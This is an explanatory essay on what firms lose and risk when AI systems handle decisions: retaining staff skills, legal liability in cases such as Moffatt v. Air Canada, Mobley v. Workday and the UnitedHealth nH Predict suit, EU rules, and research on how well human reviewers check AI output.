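New tools have made many skills unnecessary without doing any harm. An accountant who cannot multiply with logarithm tables is no worse at her job, and a firm that made her practise would waste money. On this view, worrying about clerks who can no longer process refunds by hand is mostly nostalgia.

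The argument is sound for tools like the calculator, which is almost never wrong and costs little to replace. When it breaks, the accountant can tell. An AI agent that misapplies the refund rule keeps sending plausible replies, so the shop needs someone who can see that they are wrong. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a control system can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until the fault is out of control.

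It also matters whether the work can stop. Bainbridge observes that if shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically and nobody needs to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so somebody has to be able to fly it. Most office work falls between the two. A shop can delay refunds for a day, but a two-week delay in December would be a serious problem.

A firm can estimate what a retained skill is worth by multiplying the chance of needing it by the loss it would prevent. Suppose the shop's agent has a 20% chance each year of being down for two weeks. The outage would cost $60,000 if nobody remembered how to handle refunds and $15,000 if staff had kept in practice. Keeping them in practice is worth 0.2 × $45,000, or $9,000 a year. If ten clerks each spend two hours a month processing refunds without the agent, at $30 an hour, the practice costs $7,200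 a year, so it is worth doing.

This result depends on the chance of a long outage. If a second agent from another supplier reduced that chance to 5%, the same practice would be worth only $2,250. The shop could then cut the drill back to two or three clerks and let the others' skills lapse.

However, a drill can also reveal the agent's error rate if the clerks decide real cases before seeing the agent's answers, because the shop can then compare the two. At ten minutes a case, ten clerks would decide 120 refunds a month, and their disagreements with the agent would show a manager which cases to check. A shop with a second agent might keep the full drill for this reason alone.

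The drill can be simple. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, though training fast reactions requires a realistic one. For refunds, a folder of old cases would probably do. It should include some unusual cases, because nobody can rehearse a fault that has never happened, and staff who have only practised following a procedure will struggle when it doesn't fit.

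Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. After an agent has run for two years without trouble, the drills may be the only practice the clerks get, but their manager will be tempted to cancel them.

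## Who is legally answerable for an automated decision

If a firm's staff no longer notice an AI system's errors, the first person to object may be someone an error has harmed. If that person sues, the court becomes a forum in Bovens's sense, and it can order payment. An AI system has no legal personality, so the person must sue the firm that used it, the vendor that supplied it or, much less often, an employee.

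### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned less than 1,000 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that customers could apply for one after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to an Air Canada page that said the airline did not accept requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that Air Canada could correct it, but the airline did not pay the refund.

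Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, records that the airline argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The argument in effect made the chatbot, in Rivers's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

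The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other.

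None of this required the tribunal to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not tell it. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That is a finding that its care fell short, and the decision does not describe what checks the airline had in place. The award was $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two small addition errors, and its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

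Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was not a court decision. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which sets no binding precedent. Hedley (2024), introducing the case to a private-law mailing list in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The result is still unsurprising because companies were already liable for pre-programmed tools, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from those earlier cases.

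Two weeks after the Canadian decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible when its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received them had seen warnings about errors and did not believe them. That reasoning is of little help to a firm like Air Canada, because its chatbot is useful only if customers believe what it tells them about fares.

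### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

Moffatt had a screenshot of the mistake, but a job applicant rejected by software usually has only the rejection email and may not know that software was involved.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected for every one. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers. His main surviving claims are of disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

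American laws against employment discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if the vendor does that job with AI. The court rejected the claim that Workday, the vendor in the case, was also an employment agency, because Mobley, the plaintiff, had not adequately alleged that it finds candidates for employers. The judge had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling let the case continue without finding that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

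Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable for it in this case unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

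An agent normally works under someone's control, which is hard to show when an employer cannot inspect the vendor's decision rules. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay, Chang argues that employers keep enough control because they can reconfigure the tool, audit its results, override them or cancel the contract. Chang would exempt a vendor that supplies only a database and does not score anyone. This boundary is sensible, though an appeals court could draw it elsewhere.

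Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would be a strong defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not settle a claim of disparate impact, because software can disadvantage older applicants without being given their ages. For example, it could score down a CV that lists a degree from 1995, as Mobley's does. The claimants still have to show that Workday's software disadvantaged older applicants.

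In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Chang reports that Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, and in June she let claims under California law proceed. She refused an immediate appeal on the age question on 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The two sides were still exchanging evidence then, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

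### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the UnitedHealth litigation, the parties disagree about whether an AI tool decided anything. The tool, nH Predict, comes from the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth and estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients. UnitedHealth offers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the American public insurance programme for older people. Members of these plans and the families of members who had died sued the company in November 2023.

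The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that it used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to refuse payment for care, and that employees had to follow the tool's estimates or risk dismissal. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. Even if that figure is correct, it is not the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said the tool is "used as a guide" to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

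In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. In the two surviving contract claims, customers are asking the court to enforce a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions on care. These claims survived because a judge can compare that statement with what happened without applying Medicare's rules.

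Patients must normally complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits. None of these patients had, but the court excused them because they alleged that the insurer made the process impossible to finish. They said it issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the last stage. The judge again had to assume that the allegations were true.

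UnitedHealth says medical directors reviewed the claims of the patients named in the lawsuit, and it has an internal AI Review Board. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the board's oversight of nH Predict. The court also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced the contractor and the tool together, it is unclear which was responsible for the increase. The court left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

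UnitedHealth denied the claims again in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which also notes that no court has yet certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the claimants until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At a hearing in September, she extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, so both dates may be postponed.

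### European rules on automated decisions

American claimants have to fit an automated decision into older categories such as agency or breach of contract, whereas European Union law regulates such decisions directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan would have such an effect, but refusing a refund on a pair of boots probably would not.

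The rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Firms must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough.

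In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having software produce a score and an employee issue the refusal. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that the decision was the lender's. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

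The reasoning resembles Judge Lin's. If the lender alone made the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not supply one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling does not mean that every score is a decision. A lender has a good argument that its employees decide if it can show that they often depart from the score, but not if they always follow it, whatever their job titles.

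The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit, or prices their life or health insurance, but not an ordinary refund agent. Article 14 applies mainly to the vendor, which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

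Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the vendor if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

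The Act applies in stages. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including one on using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the agreed date is 2 August 2028. The delay needed formal adoption to take effect, so a deployer should check the current consolidated text before relying on it. The delay does not affect the GDPR, and an employer that lets software reject applicants on its own already has to comply with the GDPR's Article 22.

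### Deployers, vendors and employees

The deployer is usually the easiest party to hold liable because it has the relationship with the customer or applicant. Using a vendor does not remove its responsibility. Lin's order restates the established rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a task such as hiring, so if Mobley's theory succeeds, the vendor becomes liable in addition to its customers. Similarly, under the GDPR, when two organisations are responsible for the same harm from unlawful data processing, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

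Employees seldom pay damages themselves. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the American laws on race and age discrimination, partly on the reasoning that an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its staff. A firm can still discipline an employee, fairly or not, for a system's failure. If the claimants' account of UnitedHealth is right, its employees risked dismissal for departing from the tool's output, which would leave them little practical authority to correct it.

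Firms and vendors use contracts to decide who finally bears the cost. A vendor may promise to reimburse its customer for certain claims, but often caps the total at about a year's fees. Suppose the shop pays its vendor $24,000 a year, reimbursement is capped at that amount, and the faulty refund rule described earlier causes losses of $56,000. If the shop has to compensate its customers in full, it can recover at most $24,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $32,000 itself. The shop's customers can claim from it whatever the contract says, because they are not parties to it.

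A firm can also try to limit its liability in its customer terms, as far as consumer law allows. Air Canada said its tariff protected it, but it did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and Rivers refused to take the airline's word for its contents.

Insurance spreads the cost further and can weaken the incentive to check. In the earlier example of account closures, a review would be worth $6 to the payment company if it had to pay $500 for each wrongful closure. If an insurer paid everything above the first $50, the same review would be worth $0.60, less than the $1.50 it costs. The incentive returns only if the insurer charges more to firms that don't check, or refuses to cover them.

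In 2025, the Financial Times reported on a policy sold through Lloyd's of London and developed by the start-up Armilla, which pays for certain claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. A firm needs a measured error rate to buy such cover. Other insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 those in America have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A firm's general liability policy may therefore not cover its chatbot.

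### Does liability make firms check more?

Small claims add little to a company's financial incentive to review automated answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers wrong advice that costs each of them $650, and 1% of them take the company to a tribunal and win. The customers lose $650,000 and the company pays back $6,500. With the earlier error rate of 2% and detection rate of 60%, reviewing an answer would save customers $7.80 on average. It would save the company about 8 cents, far less than the review costs.

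Legal fees and bad publicity add to the company's share of the loss. One complaint can expose an error that affects many customers, and it may do so without a lawsuit. An Air Canada employee noted the chatbot's error for correction a year before the tribunal ruled.

Larger losses and group claims provide a stronger incentive. *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, in the Star Tribune, reports allegations that patients paid up to $70,000 for continuing care. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) also argues that all members overpaid for their insurance, which would let the court calculate damages for the whole group without examining each person's medical needs. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. Even on the timetable set in May, the case would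 not be ready for trial until four years after it began, so a manager with a one-year budget has little reason to worry about it.

Claimants also struggle to get evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data either, because its standard contract gives ownership of that data to the customer (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The claimants may have to seek it from many employers. Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to PYMNTS. In the UnitedHealth case, the claimants can see documents on how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve, but not its source code, data or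 rules.

The ruling on bias tests could encourage firms to test more, since they have less to fear from looking for bias if they know the results will stay private. It could also lead them to route the work through lawyers and keep the results from the engineers and managers who could fix the problem. But under full disclosure, a review board that expects opponents to read its minutes may put fewer doubts in writing.

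European lawmakers have tried to make claims easier to prove. Under a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product, including software, was defective if the company refuses. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help a rejected job applicant or a traveller who paid too much for a ticket. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in other claims about AI.

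Regulators can demand records and impose fines even when each person has lost too little to sue, and a GDPR fine for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In the United States, however, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to Chang. Private claimants can still bring these cases, so for now much of the pressure on American firms to check hiring software depends on people like Mobley and on how well their lawyers do. Law360 reports that in January 2026 a judge said evidence indicated Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

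## How well people check decisions they share with AI

Companies often defend an automated decision by pointing to the employee who approved it, and European law requires human oversight of some systems. A company's defence is weak if the employee did not check the decision carefully. The earlier examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of errors. In practice, that share depends partly on the reviewer's effort, and reviewers have less reason to make an effort when the AI system performs well.

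### A model of authority and effort

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask who should have the final say when an employee and an AI system work on the same problem. They adapt an older economic theory of authority inside firms.

Suppose a shop's clerk and its AI agent are both looking for the best way to settle a complaint. The best option for the shop is worth *B* to it, and the clerk's favourite option is worth *b* to her. The shop's and the clerk's interests partly agree, so the shop gets *αB* from the clerk's favourite and she gets *βb* from the shop's. Both *α* and *β* are above 0 and at most 1, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The remaining options would hurt both the shop and the clerk, so a clerk who does not know which option is which does nothing, and both get zero.

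The AI finds the shop's best option with probability *E* and otherwise gives no answer. The clerk's effort, *e*, is the chance that she finds out what the options are worth. The burden of that effort on her, *g(e)*, grows faster the harder she tries. The shop decides in advance whether the clerk or the AI has authority, and the other can still make a suggestion.

If the clerk has authority, she chooses her own favourite when her investigation succeeds. When it fails, she takes the AI's suggestion if there is one. Her expected payoff is

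*eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g(e)*.

A little more effort makes her more likely to get *b* and less likely to fall back on the AI, which is worth *Eβb* to her on average. She stops trying harder when the extra cost equals the difference:

*g′(e)* = *b*(1 − *Eβ*).

If the AI has authority, it chooses the shop's best option whenever it finds it, whatever the clerk has learned. Her payoff is then

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g(e)*.

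Her work now matters only when the AI is silent, so the condition becomes

*g′(e)* = *b*(1 − *E*).

Since *β* is at most 1, the right-hand side is never larger under AI authority, and it is smaller whenever the clerk would have preferred a different option. Giving the AI authority therefore lowers her effort. A more capable AI also lowers her effort, whoever has authority, because a higher *E* reduces both expressions.

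Let effort cost *e*²/2, so that *g′(e)* is *e*, and let *B* = 1, *b* = 0.6, *E* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5. The clerk's effort is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.42, when she has authority, and 0.6 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.24, when the AI has it. The shop's payoff also depends on *α*.

| Arrangement | Clerk's effort | Shop's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | Shop's payoff if *α* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.420 |
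| Clerk has authority, AI suggests | 0.42 | 0.726 | 0.642 |
| AI has authority, clerk suggests | 0.24 | 0.686 | 0.667 |

The shop does better to leave the clerk in charge when her favourite is nearly as good for the shop as its own, and to give the AI authority when hers is only 70% as good. The two arrangements are equally good when *α* is about 0.78.

The clerk's authority is valuable here only because it makes her work harder. If her effort were 0.42 either way, the shop would get 0.751 from AI authority at *α* = 0.9, more than the 0.726 it gets from hers. The shop would do better under AI authority whenever both found an answer, because the AI would choose the shop's favourite and she would choose her own. Authority also motivates her only if she would choose differently from the AI. With *β* = 1, she is just as happy with the shop's favourite, so her effort is 0.24 under either arrangement.

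An AI system can even make the shop worse off. Suppose the clerk cares more about the outcome, so that *b* = 1. Without AI she always investigates successfully, and at *α* = 0.9 the shop gets 0.90. If the shop gives her an AI that finds the best option 60% of the time and leaves her in charge, her effort falls to 0.70 and the shop's payoff to 0.81. Athey and colleagues conclude that, to keep employees working, a firm may sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or an "antagonistic AI", whose suggestions the employees dislike. Athey told Miller (2020), who described the model for Stanford's business school, that a firm might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention", even where the AI could decide better.

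### An AI that is confidently wrong

The basic model leaves out the errors that review is supposed to catch, because its AI either finds the shop's best option or makes no recommendation. In an extension, the AI sometimes recommends an option that suits both sides less well, which is the closest the paper comes to modelling a confident mistake.

Adding such mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose 5% of the AI's answers cost the shop 2 instead of earning it 1. At *α* = 0.7, where AI authority had been better, the shop now gets 0.577 if the AI has authority and 0.590 if the clerk does. This is because a clerk with authority ignores a bad answer if she has investigated successfully, while an AI with authority acts on it whatever she knows. This calculation keeps her effort at the earlier levels. If she knew about the mistakes and they hurt her too, she would have more reason to investigate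 when in charge, which would widen the gap.

The model also assumes that a clerk whose investigation succeeds learns the truth. A real reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case and still reach the wrong conclusion, or change a decision that was right. The model is therefore best for explaining why reviewers' effort falls, while experiments are needed to measure how much that effort improves decisions.

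### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates qualified.

Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. The instructions gave the system's accuracy, and recruiters could test it on eight practice applications. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Recruiters made the final decision in every group, so the experiment tested the effect of changing *E*, not of changing who had authority.

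The table covers the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each group's accuracy and time figures are the average for recruiters without AI plus that group's estimated difference from it.

| AI system | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
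| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% system spent roughly ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI or the 85% system. They also followed its advice less often. They opened about the same number of sections on each application as the other recruiters, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had read.

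The evidence is weak for the paper's better-known finding, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. The share of correct answers differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. When Dell'Acqua weighted each answer by the recruiter's stated confidence, the result was borderline, as chance would produce a gap that large 5–6% of the time.

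The results only partly fit the model of Athey and colleagues. Effort was lower with the better AI, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that any useful AI lowers effort below the level without AI, but the 75% system raised effort and the 85% system left it about the same. Perhaps a doubtful recommendation gives a recruiter more to think about.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues instead that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks such as assessing job applications. Recruiters using the better AI judged 74% of applications correctly, but would have judged about 85% correctly if they had accepted all its answers. Even recruiters who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time overruled it on 15% of applications, and nearly all of those changes were mistakes.

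Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", for example, so it is unclear what made recruiters behave differently. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Collins's argument is stronger for a task with one measurable criterion. The recruiters had the authority to overrule the AI and a financial reason to be accurate, but they probably knew little about the candidates that the AI did not. But an employer filling a real job usually wants qualities that no test has measured, and may learn something at interview that was not in the application. The employer also has to answer rejected candidates who ask for a reason.

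### What 420 papers say about people working with AI

A single experiment can easily give an unusual result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured each difference in performance with Hedges' *g*, which makes it possible to combine studies that use different scales. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples.

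People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. If people alone average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average 75.3. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.35. If the better one alone averages 80 with the same standard deviation, the combination would average 76.5.

The second figure comes from a much smaller group of 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. The true average probably lies between −0.52 and −0.18. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. In their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, they found a similar pattern, with averages of 0.64 and −0.23.

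Comparing people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a firm has to choose in advance. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. People gained more from AI where the AI alone was better than they were. Combinations also did better where people and AI took different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

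AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, so some errors may remain. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an auditing agent using another company's model checked separate samples of the same size. The auditor found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its sample of extracted results, which is reassuring, but that sample covered only 30 of the 420 papers.

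The experiments behind the figure of −0.35 measure performance, such as speed, accuracy or creative quality, and not accountability, so the figure is not a reason for a firm to remove its reviewers. An AI system could score 80 alone while nobody at the firm could tell a customer why it refused her a refund. A clerk working with the system might bring the average down to 76.5 but be able to explain and correct each refusal. The clerk might equally approve every decision without reading it, and then the firm would have neither the higher score nor an explanation.

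Averages can also hide which errors matter. A reviewer who adds three wrong $40 refunds but prevents one wrong $5,000 account closure raises the error count by two and saves $4,880. The experiments also include any task that a person and a generative AI system did together, so many do not involve checking a finished decision.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can make a good decision worse despite working hard. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts she already knows.

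Suppose a clerk thinks a complaint is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. She reads a courier's note that is three times as likely to appear in dishonest cases as in honest ones, which raises the chance of dishonesty to 75%. The AI has read the same note and also reports 75%. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she triples the odds again, from 3:1 to 9:1, and becomes 90% sure. If the shop refuses refunds when the chance of dishonesty is above 80%, she refuses one that either of them alone would have paid.

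In Amin and colleagues' model, the effect of AI advice is the value of its new information minus the harm people do by misusing the advice. When the AI relies mostly on facts the person lacks, even a mediocre system helps. When the person and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a strong one makes them better. When they share nearly all their evidence, the firm should let either the person or the AI decide alone. If AI keeps improving in the model but people do not learn to use it better, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the most accurate decisions.

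This theory has some experimental support. Amin and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined them badly with their own information. They also cite research in which explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. But in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. Both findings can be true, since an explanation could make people more likely to accept advice, good or bad, and the average benefit would then depend on how often the advice was good.

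### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers in experiments at least look at each case, but a firm can set up the work so that its reviewers barely have the chance. In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum jointly reported on how these reviews worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers.

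Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. It pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to a company doctor, who can sign a refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once.

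ProPublica also described the incentives. Refusing a claim after an individual review can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so paying for a minor test was often cheaper until PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. It expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Its doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

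Cigna calls the reporting inaccurate. It says PxDx is simple sorting software that involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that nobody goes without care, because the check happens after treatment. It says most patients should owe nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal.

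If Cigna is right about the technology, PxDx is weak evidence about AI, but it is still good evidence about how well people check automated decisions, because the doctors had the same job as a clerk who confirms an AI agent's refunds.

Cigna's description of PxDx also makes it unclear what a doctor's signature adds. Software can settle a claim without a doctor if matching two codes is enough, and 1.2 seconds is far too short if the claim needs medical judgement. One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay and upheld its refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. The record contained information missing from the codes, but by former employees' accounts of the system, the first reviewer would not have seen it.

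As of August 2026, no court had decided whether this review was adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The surviving claims concern Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests and California's unfair competition law. The patients argue that California requires a licensed doctor, not a computer, to decide what is medically necessary. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to request a class action.

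### Rules that require a person, and who takes the blame

Lawmakers like human review because it seems to keep the benefits of automation and remove the danger. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should have rejected. The policies therefore give false reassurance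 and can let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means that reviewers achieve nothing. Alibaba's service workers often rescued a conversation when they took over early. But the second criticism holds even if reviewers are fairly useful, as long as the organisation overestimates them. Suppose an AI system that closes accounts saves a company $60 per closure in staff time. It is wrong 2% of the time and each error costs $5,000, so the expected loss without review is $100 per closure. If the company believes its reviewers catch 60% of errors, it expects to lose only $40 and adopts the system for a net gain of $20. If they actually catch 5%, it loses $95 and is $35 worse off per closure. If the company had not counted on review, it would have seen that the errors would cost more than the system saved.

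Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. A private company has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it can easily ask for the evidence. Green has applied the criticism to companies too. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on the people who review Google's bans of Gmail accounts, who "are on a tight schedule" and may not be good at judging such cases.

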